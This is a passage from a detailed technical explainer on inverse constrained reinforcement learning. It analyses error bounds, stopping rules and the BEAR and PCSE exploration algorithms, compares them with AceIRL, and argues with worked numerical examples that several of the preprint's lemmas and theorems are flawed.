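where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of a pair and $\min^+|A_r|$ is the smallest non-zero size of any reward advantage. The cap at $C_{\max}$ is trivial, since two numbers between 0 and $C_{\max}$ cannot differ by more than that.

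The outer γ appears because the learner knows the immediate reward and can only be wrong about what comes later. The $3+\gamma$ is the sum of 2 for transitions and $1+\gamma$ for the expert's policy. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the range of the value function, and the other comes from errors accumulating over later steps. The small term $(1-\gamma)$ in the brackets comes from the error in later costs. That error has only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the $(1-\gamma)$ cancels the extra one.

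The division by the smallest advantage comes from $\zeta$. For a hard constraint, $c=A_r\zeta$, so $\zeta$ can be as large as $C_{\max}/\min^+|A_r|$. If an action has an advantage of 0.1 and a cost of 1, then $\zeta$ is 10, and an error of 0.01 in the advantage becomes an error of 0.1 in the cost. With an advantage of 0.01, the same error becomes an error of 1. Under a soft constraint, an action may also lead to high costs later, and $\zeta$ can then exceed the preprint's limit by a factor of up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Metelli and colleagues' reward bound has no such division, because their version of $\zeta$ is in units of reward and never exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

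The learner doesn't know the smallest advantage and can only estimate it from the transitions and policy it is still learning, so it cannot compute σ without a guess. σ is also the same for every pair, even though the smallest advantage may occur at only one of them, so a pair's bound depends only on how often the learner has visited it. As in the rickety bridge example, an efficient learner concentrates on actions whose advantage is close to zero, but $C_k$ alone does not identify them.

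### What counts as accurate

Yue, Li and Liu make the two-sided guarantee precise as follows. Let $\mathcal C$ be the true feasible cost set and $\hat{\mathcal C}$ the recovered one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, two conditions must hold for all states and first actions:

$$\text{for every } c\in\mathcal C:\quad \inf_{\hat c\in\hat{\mathcal C}}\;\sup_{\pi^*}\;\big|Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a)-Q_{\hat c}^{\pi^*}(s,a)\big|\le\varepsilon ,$$

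$$\text{for every } \hat c\in\hat{\mathcal C}:\quad \inf_{c\in\mathcal C}\;\sup_{\hat\pi^*}\;\big|Q_c^{\hat\pi^*}(s,a)-Q_{\hat c}^{\hat\pi^*}(s,a)\big|\le\varepsilon .$$

The first condition (completeness) compares costs along policies $\pi^*$ that are optimal under the true cost. The second (accuracy) compares them along policies $\hat\pi^*$ that are optimal under the estimated cost in the estimated environment. The learner would go on to use these policies, so accuracy matters more for safety. Both comparisons take place in the real environment.

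*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) criticises the related criterion of Lindner and colleagues, which compares the returns of two policies. That criterion does not properly account for errors in the estimated transitions, and it can indicate perfect recovery even when the sets of rewards are far apart. The cost version avoids this because it compares two cost functions along the same policy from every starting pair. If the difference is zero everywhere, the cost functions are identical.

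However, the preprint's lemma that *any* true cost function and *any* recovered one differ by at most $C_k$ can't be right. Costs of 0.01 and 1 on the shortcut both explain the expert's behavior, and no amount of data will reduce the difference between them. The criterion requires only that each function have some close counterpart, which is all the propagation lemma provides.

Even this weaker claim fails in the second direction when an action earns exactly as much as the expert's. The route that passes the puddle on the left, for example, has a reward advantage of zero. If the ground is slippery, the learner has to estimate the transitions, and its estimate of the advantage may well be slightly positive. The recovered set then contains cost functions that assign this route a cost of 1, while every function in the true set assigns it zero. More samples bring the estimated advantage closer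 to zero, but the gap remains 1 as long as the estimate is positive. The formula for σ doesn't cover this case because it excludes advantages that are exactly zero. A learner could avoid the problem by treating an action as constraint-violating only if its estimated advantage exceeds the margin of error.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli found similar jumps for rewards. If the reward can depend only on the state, two transition models can be arbitrarily close while their feasible sets stay at least 1 apart, on a scale from −1 to 1.

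If there are no such ties and the constraint is hard, the bound is loose. The set consists of the costs that are positive where the advantage is positive and zero elsewhere. Once the learner has the sign of every advantage right, the recovered set equals the true one, and both conditions hold for any ε. Further sampling would still lower $C_k$ but would not improve the recovered set.

### When to stop

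The learner can stop once it knows that the criterion holds. Yue, Li and Liu give two sufficient conditions. The simpler one is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a} C_k(s,a)\le\varepsilon .$$

It assumes that the agent incurs the largest remaining error at every step. Before the learner has any useful data, the left-hand side is $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible total cost.

The other condition adds up the errors that a policy would actually encounter:

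$$\big\|\mu_0^{T}(I-\gamma P\pi)^{-1}C_k\big\|_\infty\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $\mu_0$ describes where the agent starts and the inverse matrix adds up discounted visits to each pair. Suppose γ is 0.9, one pair still has a bound of 1, and all the others have reached 0.05. Under the first rule, the error could be as large as 10. But if the policy spends only 2% of its discounted time at the badly known pair, the second rule gives $10\times(0.98\times0.05+0.02\times1)=0.69$, which is good enough for ε = 1.

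The second rule saves samples by ignoring places where the agent will hardly ever go, but it is harder to apply. Its sum uses the true transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't have. According to the preprint's appendix, the rule must also hold for every policy that might be optimal, starting from the worst possible pair instead of the usual start. The example above would then fail, because an agent that starts at the badly known pair incurs an error of 1 immediately and more later. The second rule also needs the bound to be right for each pair separately, which the two-plank bridge rules out. The first rule uses only the largest bound, so it avoids this problem.

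### Putting in numbers

Consider a grid of 49 states with 8 actions, γ = 0.9, a maximum reward and cost of 1, a smallest advantage of 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Then

$$\sigma=\frac{0.9\times(3.9/0.1+0.1)}{0.01}=3{,}519 .$$

Of this, 3,510 comes from the error in the reward advantage and only 9 from the error in later costs. $C_k$ contains no information until the bound falls below its trivial value of 1, which requires $N$ to exceed $\sigma^2\ell/2$. Since $\ell$ grows with $N$, we solve for $N$ numerically and get about $3.2\times10^8$ visits to the pair.

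Stopping with ε = 1, a tenth of the largest possible total cost, requires every pair's bound to fall to 0.1. This takes about $3.8\times10^{10}$ visits per pair, or $1.5\times10^{13}$ for all 392 pairs. A simulator running a million steps per second would need nearly six months.

The table shows how the numbers change with one assumption at a time.

| Setting | σ | Visits per pair until the bound drops below 1 | Visits per pair until it reaches 0.1 |
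|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3,519 | 3.2 × 10⁸ | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Expert's policy known exactly | 1,809 | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 9.6 × 10⁹ |
| Total reward never exceeds 1 | 360 | 2.7 × 10⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁸ |
| Smallest advantage 0.01 | 35,109 | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ | 4.4 × 10¹² |
| γ = 0.5 | 71 | 8.9 × 10⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁷ |

Some of the excess is easy to remove. If the expert is deterministic, one query per state reveals its policy, which cuts the visits to about a quarter. The general formula allows for state values up to 10, but in a task that ends at a goal worth 1, no state is worth more than 1. Using this lower limit reduces the visits by a factor of over a hundred. The effect of a small advantage is harder to avoid. For comparison, with the same γ and δ and a maximum reward of 1, the 2021 bound for recovering a reward falls below 1 after about 4,600 visits.

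Even so, the formula greatly exaggerates the difficulty. The rickety bridge with $p=0.75$ had an advantage of only about 0.017, and roughly 1,700 crossings put the estimate two standard errors above the threshold. With 0.017 as the smallest advantage, the bound would require more than ten billion visits to each pair before it dropped below 1. The bridge example had only one unknown probability and used a weaker standard of confidence, but these differences can't explain a factor of several million. The bound is so large because it covers the case where the errors at every step point in the same direction and the values vary as much as possible.

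A sharper inequality such as Bernstein's might help, because it accounts for how much the next state's value varies. Metelli and colleagues doubted that it would improve the power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in their own result, partly because they would need the variance of an unknown value function. That objection is weaker for constraints, where the dominant error involves a value function that the learner can estimate because the reward is known.

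With the preprint's constants, every pair would keep a bound of 1 throughout a realistic run, so the learner would have no reason to prefer one pair over another, and neither stopping rule would take effect. An engineer could instead replace σ with a much smaller number chosen by trial and error. Since σ is the same for all pairs, this doesn't change their order, and the learner still goes first to the pairs it has visited least. But the stopping rule loses its guarantee, so a δ of 0.05 no longer means that the procedure succeeds 95% of the time.

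## Exploring where the constraint estimate is most uncertain

The bound $C_k(s,a)$ on a state-action pair's cost error shrinks only when the learner visits that pair. To reduce the largest bounds, the learner has to decide which pairs to visit and how to reach them. Most ICRL methods use a general-purpose exploration rule for this, and Yue, Li and Liu compared their algorithms with four such rules.

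### Four general-purpose rules

Random exploration picks every action with equal probability. It eventually tries everything, but it can take a very long time to reach distant states. If reaching a state takes five specific moves from the start and there are eight actions at each step, a random walk gets there directly about once in $8^5 = 32{,}768$ attempts.

Under ε-greedy exploration, the learner usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small fixed probability ε it takes a random one. (This ε is unrelated to the accuracy ε.) The learner therefore stays close to the path it already prefers. With eight actions and a 10% chance of a random choice, the probability of three particular deviations in a row is about two in a million.

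An upper confidence bound rule adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries the action more often. This works well for finding reward, because the learner soon abandons actions that can't turn out to be the best. But a learner using the rule to find constraints would keep taking the highest-earning shortcut long after it was clear that the shortcut earns more than the expert's route. It could also neglect a rickety bridge whose estimated reward is still too close to that of the expert's route to tell which is higher.

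In maximum-entropy exploration, the agent acts as randomly as it can while still earning a good reward. Several ICRL methods use it during training, including the one Malik, Anwar and colleagues tested on the ant robot. Yue, Li and Liu object that it favours actions the agent has selected less often but largely ignores errors in the estimated transitions and expert policy. For example, if the estimated reward for crossing a bridge stays the same, the agent will cross it just as often after a million crossings as it did at the start.

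### How BEAR explores

BEAR sets the real reward aside during exploration and uses the error bound instead. Each round has four steps:

1. Treat $C_k(s,a)$ as the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and find the policy $\pi_k$ that collects the largest discounted total.
2. Follow $\pi_k$ for $n_e$ episodes, recording where each action leads and asking in each state what the expert would do.
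3. Update the counts, the estimated transitions and expert policy, and the bounds.
4. Stop if $\max_{s,a} C_k(s,a)/(1-\gamma) \le \varepsilon$. Otherwise, plan again with the new bounds.

The first step is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any solver works. Yue, Li and Liu define this problem with the true transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't have. The learner can either plan with its estimates or use a solver that collects more samples. Yue, Li and Liu cite a textbook result to argue that the extra samples would not change the order of their bound, but that result assumes a generative model and covers a single planning problem, whereas BEAR solves a new one every round. Planning with the estimates avoids this difficulty because it needs no new samples.

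The learner has to plan ahead because the way to an unfamiliar place may lead through familiar ones. At the foot of the two-plank bridge from the earlier example, the learner can step onto the first plank or take the detour. From the first plank, it can step onto the second or turn back, and the detour has one further step. Every episode ends after two moves, and $\gamma = 0.9$. To keep the numbers small, this example uses the bound $\min\{1,\, 2/\sqrt{N}\}$, which leaves out the logarithm and replaces the very large σ. So far, the learner has stepped onto the first plank and turned back 400 times, and has taken the detour 100 times. Each round has 100 episodes.

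| Pair | Visits (bound) before round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step onto the first plank | 400 (0.100) | 500 (0.089) | 500 (0.089) |
| Turn back | 400 (0.100) | 400 (0.100) | 400 (0.100) |
| Step onto the second plank | 0 (1.000) | 100 (0.200) | 100 (0.200) |
| Take the detour | 100 (0.200) | 100 (0.200) | 200 (0.141) |
| Continue along the detour | 100 (0.200) | 100 (0.200) | 200 (0.141) |

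BEAR adds up the bounds along each route. The total is $0.1 + 0.9\times1 = 1.0$ for crossing both planks and $0.2 + 0.9\times0.2 = 0.38$ for the detour, so BEAR crosses. A learner that compared only the two actions at the foot of the bridge would take the detour, since 0.2 is more than 0.1. Crossing lowers the largest bound from 1 to 0.2 and the quantity in the stopping test from 10 to 2.

In round 2, crossing is worth only $0.089 + 0.9\times0.2 = 0.27$, so BEAR takes the detour. The stopping quantity stays at 2 because the second plank still has a bound of 0.2. Crossing is now worth very slightly more than the detour. A third round on the bridge would bring the largest bound down to 0.141 and the stopping quantity to 1.41, which is low enough to stop when ε = 1.5.

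Once every bound is below the cap, BEAR's route depends only on its visit counts and its model of the environment, because all pairs share the same σ. It would therefore gather the same data if it were inferring a reward instead of constraints. Researchers call this approach reward-free exploration, since the data should be useful whatever reward the learner later plans for. *Reward Compatibility* describes its use in sample-efficient methods for recovering rewards.

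### The theorem and its hidden sixth power

Yue, Li and Liu prove the following bound in their preprint. If BEAR stops after round $K$ with accuracy $\varepsilon_K$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it meets the two-sided criterion after

$$n \le \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\check\sigma^2 SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon_K^2}\right)$$

samples, where $\check\sigma$ is the larger of $\sigma$ and $\sqrt2\,C_{\max}$. In the 49-state grid of the previous section, $\sigma$ was 3,519 and $C_{\max}$ was 1, so the two sigmas are equal.

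In this form, the bound seems to grow only with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$. But σ contains the same square, and the theorem squares σ again. Written out for the usual case $\check\sigma=\sigma$, the bound is

$$n \le \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2 C_{\max}^2\Big(\frac{R_{\max}(3+\gamma)}{\min^+|A_r|}+1-\gamma\Big)^2 SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon_K^2}\right).$$

If the smallest advantage stays the same, moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by more than a million. Part of this increase occurs because the largest possible total cost, $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, grows with γ, so a fixed ε allows a smaller error relative to that total. If the user sets ε to a fixed fraction of the total instead, two of the six powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ cancel and the factor is around ten thousand.

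Yue, Li and Liu prove a bound of the same order for uniform sampling from a generative model. In each round, the uniform-sampling learner draws equally many samples from every pair, queries the expert, updates its bounds and applies the same stopping test. The theorem therefore implies that a learner that has to move through the environment to collect samples needs about as many as one with a simulator, but it does not establish that BEAR beats uniform sampling or any of the four general-purpose rules.

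### The proof

A travelling learner can't fix in advance how often it will visit each pair, because the transitions are random. The proof therefore uses expected visit counts. $\bar N_k(s,a)$ adds up the probabilities of visiting the pair at each step of each round so far. A standard result connects it to the actual count $N_k$. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, every pair satisfies

$$N_k(s,a) \ge \tfrac12 \bar N_k(s,a) - \log\frac{2SA}{\delta}$$

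in every round. With 49 states, 8 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 9.7, so a pair with 100 expected visits has had at least 40 actual ones.

If the expected count is at least four times the logarithm, the actual count is at least a quarter of the expected one. If it is smaller, the cap $C_{\max}$ already limits the error. Combining the two cases gives

$$C_k(s,a)^2 \le \frac{2\bar\ell_k(s,a)\,\check\sigma^2}{\bar N_k(s,a)},$$

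where $\bar\ell_k$ is the earlier logarithm $\ell$ with the expected count in place of the actual one. Setting the right-hand side equal to $(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2$ shows how many expected visits a pair needs:

$$\bar N = \frac{2\check\sigma^2\bar\ell}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is about four times the number for uniform sampling, because the proof goes from actual to expected counts. Summing it over all $SA$ pairs gives the theorem.

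### What the proof leaves out: states that are hard to reach

The last step is correct for a generative model, where the learner can stop sampling a pair as soon as it has enough data. A learner that has to travel between pairs may have to revisit some of them many times after it has enough data on them, just to reach others. When the stopping test succeeds, every pair has therefore had at least the required number of visits, but the proof uses that number as an upper bound.

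Suppose every action at the start leads to an island with probability $p$ and otherwise ends the episode. The island offers two actions, and the expert avoids the one that earns 0.5 more reward. Counting the end of the episode as a state, there are three states with two actions each, which makes six state-action pairs. If each pair needs $m$ visits, the proof's total is $6m$. But the two island actions alone need $2m$ visits to the island, which take $2m/p$ episodes on average. With $p = 0.001$, that is $2{,}000m$ episodes, more than 300 times the proof's total.

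Making $p$ smaller increases this factor without limit, while everything in the theorem's formula stays the same. σ doesn't change because all actions at the start are equivalent and so have zero advantage, which leaves the 0.5 on the island as the smallest non-zero advantage. The preprint's theorem is therefore false as stated. The criterion requires accurate costs from every starting pair, including those on the island, and no learner can find out what the expert avoids on the island without visiting it.

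The proof never uses the fact that BEAR explores where the bounds are large, which is another sign that something is missing. It would give the same result for random exploration, which can need tens of thousands of episodes to reach a state five moves away. The theorem also covers only runs that stop. If $p$ is zero, the bounds on the island stay at $C_{\max}$ and BEAR never stops, unless ε is so large that the stopping test succeeds without any data. A designer would have to remove unreachable states from the problem before running BEAR.

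BEAR's planning can make the delay worse. The plan multiplies the bounds on the island by the small chance of getting there, but the stopping test gives them full weight. Suppose the learner can either try for the island, again with $p = 0.001$, or take a five-step walk with no choices. With the simplified bound from the bridge example and a target of 0.2 for every pair, the learner needs about 200,000 attempts to reach the island often enough. Since BEAR always picks the option with the larger total, it would also have taken the walk about three million times by then.

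The occupancy-weighted stopping rule, which weights each bound by how often a policy visits the pair, does not let the learner ignore the island, because the rule must also hold from the worst possible start, which here is the island. If it had to hold only from the real start, the learner could safely ignore the island, since even a bound of 1 there would add only $0.9\times0.001 = 0.0009$ to the total. But dropping the worst-start requirement would weaken the criterion, which requires accuracy from every pair. BEAR's theorem uses the simpler rule in any case.

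Yue, Li and Liu still describe both algorithms as having "tractable sample complexity" in the abstract of the published version, and they describe BEAR the same way in their 2025 poster. Neither mentions a reachability condition, but an abstract or poster would rarely list one, so the objection applies to the preprint's theorem.

### AceIRL, the earlier algorithm for rewards

Lindner and colleagues had already dealt with hard-to-reach states in AceIRL (Active exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning), the algorithm they proposed for recovering rewards. It works with episodes of a fixed length $H$ and no discounting. The simpler of its two versions, AceIRL Greedy, explores much as BEAR does. It keeps an error bound $C_k^h(s,a)$ on the recovered reward for each pair and time step $h$, and adds up these bounds from the end of the episode backwards:

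$$E_k^h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M_k^{h+1}(s')\,\hat P(s'|s,a)+C_k^h(s,a).$$

Here $M_k^{h+1}(s')$ is the largest total over all actions in the next state $s'$ at step $h+1$. The algorithm caps the result at $(H-h)R_{\max}$, the most reward possible in the remaining steps.

In each state, the learner takes the action with the largest $E_k^h$. It stops when $4\max_a E_k^0(s_0,a)\le\varepsilon$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The factor of 4 covers two differences for each of two policies: the difference between the real and estimated environments, and the difference between the true and recovered rewards.

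The main difference from BEAR is that this test measures the error only from $s_0$. As Lindner and colleagues explain, a mistake about a hard-to-reach state hardly affects the resulting policy's performance. Their sum also uses the estimated transitions $\hat P$, so the learner can compute it, and their proof accounts for the errors in that estimate.

They prove that AceIRL Greedy needs at most

$$n\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^5R_{\max}^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

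samples, the same order as their bound for uniform sampling from a generative model. The fifth power allows the reward to change with the time step. For uniform sampling, a reward that stays the same reduces it to the fourth. Since $H$ plays roughly the role of $1/(1-\gamma)$, BEAR's bound has two more powers than this, which come from the error in the reward advantage.

This proof tracks the error from the start instead of a quota of visits for each pair. Until the algorithm stops, ε is at most eight times the expected sum of the bounds $C_k^h$ along the exploration path. That sum weights each pair's bound by the probability of visiting the pair in that round, which is also the amount by which the pair's expected count grows. An island that the learner reaches with probability 0.001 therefore adds very little to the error, even though its count grows slowly.

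Each bound shrinks like one over the square root of the count, so a pair's contributions over $T$ rounds add up to a total proportional to the square root of its final count. Summing over all pairs and time steps gives at most a constant times $H^2R_{\max}\sqrt{SA\,T}$, apart from logarithms. If the algorithm were still running after $T$ rounds, this sum would be at least $T\varepsilon$, which is impossible once $T$ exceeds about $H^4R_{\max}^2SA/\varepsilon^2$. Each round takes $H$ steps, so the bound on the total number of steps scales with $H^5$. Unlike BEAR's proof, this one shows that the algorithm stops, and it relies on the policy exploring where the errors are largest.

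The argument does not carry over directly to constraints, because it needs an error bound that is valid for each pair separately, and $C_k$ is not valid in this way in the two-plank bridge example. A repaired algorithm would have to carry the uncertainty about the second plank back to the first, much as $E_k^h$ does. The guarantee would also be weaker, because a cost function that is accurate only from the usual start may be wrong about the island. That error becomes dangerous if the agent later works in an environment where it often lands on the island.

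### Planning for the data still to come

AceIRL Greedy and BEAR both explore where the uncertainty is currently large, and they follow the same policy for a whole round. If a round is long, most of it can be wasted. Suppose the first round on the two-plank bridge had 10,000 episodes instead of 100. BEAR would spend all of them on the bridge, and the detour's total would still be 0.38. Splitting the episodes equally would bring both routes' totals down to about 0.05.

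The full version of AceIRL predicts how often a policy would visit each state-action pair in the coming round and how far the bounds would then fall, and it chooses the policy that would leave the smallest error. It also ignores errors that affect only clearly suboptimal policies. To do this, it picks one reward function from the recovered set and keeps only the policies whose value is within $10\varepsilon_k$ of the best, where $\varepsilon_k$ is the current accuracy. Lindner and colleagues show that this optimisation problem is convex, so standard methods can solve it, though the learner must solve it every round.

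Their bound for the full version is the smaller of the previous one and

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^4R_{\max}^2SA\,\varepsilon_{\tau-1}^2}{\min_{s,a,h}\big(A^{*,h}(s,a)\big)^2\,\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\tau-1}$ is the accuracy one round before the end, and $A^{*,h}$ is how much worse an action is than the best one. As written, the minimum is always zero because it includes the best action, so the formula makes sense only if it excludes that action. Up to constants and logarithms, the new expression is smaller when $\varepsilon_{\tau-1}$ is less than $\sqrt H$ times the smallest gap. With $H=20$ and a gap of 0.1, $\varepsilon_{\tau-1}$ must be below about 0.45. Shorter rounds help because $\varepsilon_{\tau-1}$ is then closer to ε.

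Lindner and colleagues tested both versions in simulation. Their "Four Paths" environment has four chains of states with random transition probabilities and a goal on one of the chains. They also used a "Double Chain" environment from earlier work on reward-free exploration. The table gives the average number of samples, over 50 runs, that each method needed to find a reasonably good policy, defined as one with a normalised regret below 0.4, where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 the worst.

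| Environment | Episodes per round | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | Full AceIRL | Uniform sampling with a generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 50 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 | 1,900 |
| Four Paths | 100 | 17,840 | 32,760 | 14,080 | 1,900 |
| Four Paths | 200 | 17,840 | 52,000 | 16,160 | 1,900 |
| Double Chain | 50 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 | 1,980 |
| Double Chain | 100 | 23,640 | 22,200 | 15,440 | 1,980 |
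| Double Chain | 200 | 23,640 | 37,200 | 20,400 | 1,980 |

On Four Paths, the greedy version did worse than random exploration at every round length, despite its guarantee. The full version did best among the methods without a simulator, but still needed about 6 to 10 times as many samples as uniform sampling with one. Methods whose bounds are of the same order can differ by a factor this large. On a small grid where the learner replanned after every episode, the choice of method hardly mattered. Random exploration needed 45 samples, the greedy version 46 and the full version 48.

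BEAR plans the same way as AceIRL Greedy, so it is likely to perform worse when rounds are long too. An engineer who uses it should keep $n_e$ small, even though this means planning more often.

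## Restricting exploration to policies that could be optimal

BEAR keeps exploring until its cost estimates are accurate everywhere, including on routes that no sensible agent would take. In the earlier example with three routes to the goal, the expert's route has a return of 0.81 and the slow path about 0.656. A reward-maximizing agent won't choose the slow path while the expert's route is available, whatever the slow path's cost. But BEAR still explores the slow path if the learner has rarely visited it, because the error bounds there are large.

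In their preprint, Yue, Li and Liu object that BEAR reduces uncertainty about all policies when only the potentially optimal ones matter. Their second algorithm, Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration (PCSE), also targets the largest remaining error bounds. However, it searches only among policies that pass two filters, one on cost and one on reward.

### The cost filter

In round $k$, the learner takes one cost function $\hat c_k$ from its recovered set. It also has an accuracy $\varepsilon_k$, which is the largest discounted total of error bounds that any remaining candidate policy could run into. A policy $\pi$ passes the cost filter if, from every state $s$,

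$$V_{\hat c_k}^{\pi}(s)-\min_{\pi'}V_{\hat c_k}^{\pi'}(s)\;\le\;4\varepsilon_k+b .$$

The learner computes both totals with its estimated transitions. The factor of 4 ensures that it never has to reinstate a policy it has dropped. Suppose the constraint is hard, so that $b=0$. Any candidate's estimated cost is within $\varepsilon_k$ of its true cost, in this round and later ones, so the estimate can still change by up to $2\varepsilon_k$. At worst, the candidate's estimate falls by $2\varepsilon_k$ and the lowest-cost policy's estimate rises by $2\varepsilon_k$, so a candidate whose estimate is more than $4\varepsilon_k$ higher will stay above that policy.

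The preprint's appendix sets $\varepsilon_0=1/(4(1-\gamma))$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a maximum cost of 1, the initial margin is 10, the largest possible total cost, so the learner keeps every policy at first. If the shortcut has an estimated cost of 1, the learner drops the policy that always takes it once $\varepsilon_k$ is below 0.25. The learner keeps a policy that takes the shortcut 20% of the time, which has an expected cost of 0.2, until $\varepsilon_k$ is below 0.05.

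If $\hat c_k$ assigned the shortcut a cost of 0.01 instead of 1, the filter would keep the shortcut until $\varepsilon_k$ fell below 0.0025. An implementer should therefore pick a function with large costs from the recovered set.

For soft constraints, the preprint is inconsistent about the margin, which is $4\varepsilon_k+b$ in the main text and $4\varepsilon_k+2b$ in the appendix. Under either margin, the filter can remove the expert's policy, because the budget limits cost only from the actual start, while the filter checks the cost from every state. Suppose the budget is 0.4, the discount factor is 0.9, and the expert uses the whole budget on the eighth step. That step then has an undiscounted cost of $0.4/0.9^7\approx0.84$. An agent starting right before that step would incur more than twice the budget, so if a zero-cost alternative exists there, the filter eventually removes the expert's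 policy.

### The reward filter

The cost filter alone would not prevent the waste described above. The slow path and walking in circles both have zero cost as far as the learner knows, so both would pass. A reward filter alone would keep the shortcut as a candidate forever, even after the learner was sure that it was forbidden, because it earns more than the expert's route. Together, the filters should leave policies that are worth taking for their reward and that the learner can't yet rule out on cost.

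A policy passes the preprint's reward filter if, again from every state,

$$V_r^{\pi}(s)-V_r^{\hat\pi^*}(s)\;\ge\;\mathfrak R_k,\qquad \mathfrak R_k=\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(2\,\|P-\hat P\|_\infty+\|\pi^*-\hat\pi^*\|_\infty\Big).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy that obeys the true constraint and $\hat\pi^*$ is the learner's estimate of it. The first norm is the largest total error in the transition probabilities of any state-action pair, and the second is the largest total difference between the two policies in any state. Yue, Li and Liu want exploration to favour policies with high reward because only those can reveal a constraint. $\mathfrak R_k$ shrinks to zero as the estimates improve.

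The learner can't compute $\mathfrak R_k$, because it knows neither $P$ nor $\pi^*$. It could substitute upper bounds based on its visit counts, but even the exact value is usually too large to be useful. For example, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a maximum reward of 1, returns can differ by at most 10, but if $\hat\pi^*$ picks the wrong action in a single state, the second norm is 2 and contributes 180 to $\mathfrak R_k$.

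A more basic problem is that the filter, as written, admits no policies. Since $\mathfrak R_k$ is positive until the estimates are perfect, a policy has to beat the estimated best legal policy from every state. This is impossible one step from the goal, where the best legal policy steps onto the goal and no policy can earn more.

The preprint's proof doesn't reveal this because it proves a different claim. The lemma is that $\pi^*$ passes the filter. The proof shows that any policy that passes earns at least as much true reward as $\pi^*$, then concludes that $\pi^*$ passes because it earns as much as itself. That conclusion requires the converse, that any policy earning at least as much true reward as $\pi^*$ passes, which the proof doesn't show.

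Replacing $\mathfrak R_k$ with $-\mathfrak R_k$ would fix the lemma. The inequalities in the proof bound errors in both directions, so they also show that $\pi^*$ falls short of $\hat\pi^*$ by at most $\mathfrak R_k$ in the estimated environment. The filter would then keep policies that earn nearly as much as the estimated best legal policy, or more. This matches the preprint, which describes the candidates as having values close to the estimated optimum. It also matches the published version's 2025 abstract, which describes exploration "around plausibly optimal" policies, and the conference poster, which uses almost the same words. The abstract doesn't define the filters, so it doesn't show whether the sign changed.

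Even with the minus sign, the filter tightens slowly. It excludes the slow path only once $\mathfrak R_k$ falls below 0.154. If the learner already has $\hat\pi^*$ exactly right, this requires a transition error below about 0.00086 for every pair. For a bridge that holds with probability 0.95, it takes about 260,000 crossings to bring the error's standard deviation down to that level. As with $C_k$, an engineer would have to choose a smaller margin by trial and error. The rest of this section uses the minus sign.

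### The search as a linear programme

The learner now has to find the candidate policy with the largest discounted total of error bounds. Searching over policies directly is awkward, because changing an action early on changes how often the agent reaches everything after it. PCSE searches over occupancy measures instead:

$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

This is the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each pair, and the shares add up to 1. Any discounted total is then a sum weighted by these shares, divided by $1-\gamma$. Writing $C$ for the current error bounds, the search becomes

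$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\rho\ge0}\;&\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,C(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\;&\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\hat c_k(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\big(V_{\hat c_k}^{\min}+4\varepsilon_k+2b\big),\\
&\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\ge(1-\gamma)\big(V_r^{\hat\pi^*}-\mathfrak R_k\big),\\
&\sum_a\rho(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\mu_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\hat P(s'|s,a)\,\rho(s,a)\quad\text{for every }s'.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $V_{\hat c_k}^{\min}$ is the smallest possible estimated cost. The objective and constraints are linear in $\rho$, so this is a linear programme. Its solution defines the exploration policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$.

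The last line makes the time spent in a state equal to the time spent arriving there. The preprint's programme lacks this line and includes only the two filters. Omitting it would let the solution put all the learner's time on the second plank of the bridge without ever crossing the first, as if the learner had a generative model.

The programme also uses a fixed starting distribution $\mu_0$, so it applies the filters only from there. This is more sensible than checking every state, and it lets the expert pass under a soft constraint even if most of the cost comes late. But the preprint's proofs are about the stricter filters, which check every state.

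In the three-route example, suppose the constraint is hard, the shortcut has an estimated cost of 1, and $\varepsilon_k$ and $\mathfrak R_k$ are both 0.05. The cost filter then allows an expected cost of up to 0.2, and the reward filter requires a return of at least 0.76.

| Route | Return | Estimated cost | Total error bound | Share of episodes, BEAR | Share of episodes, PCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
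| Shortcut | 1.00 | 1 | 0.03 | 0% | 20% |
| Expert's route | 0.81 | 0 | 0.01 | 0% | 23% |
| Slow path | 0.656 | 0 | 0.06 | 100% | 57% |

PCSE's objective favours walking the slow path all the time, but the return would be too low. Taking the shortcut as often as the cost filter permits raises the average return, which allows the learner to take the slow path more often. Once $\varepsilon_k$ and $\mathfrak R_k$ have fallen to 0.005, the filters allow at most 2% on the shortcut and about 6% on the slow path, and the learner spends nearly all its time on the expert's route. With the preprint's plus sign, the programme would have no solution in this round, because it would require a return of 0.86 and the cost filter allows no more than 0.848.

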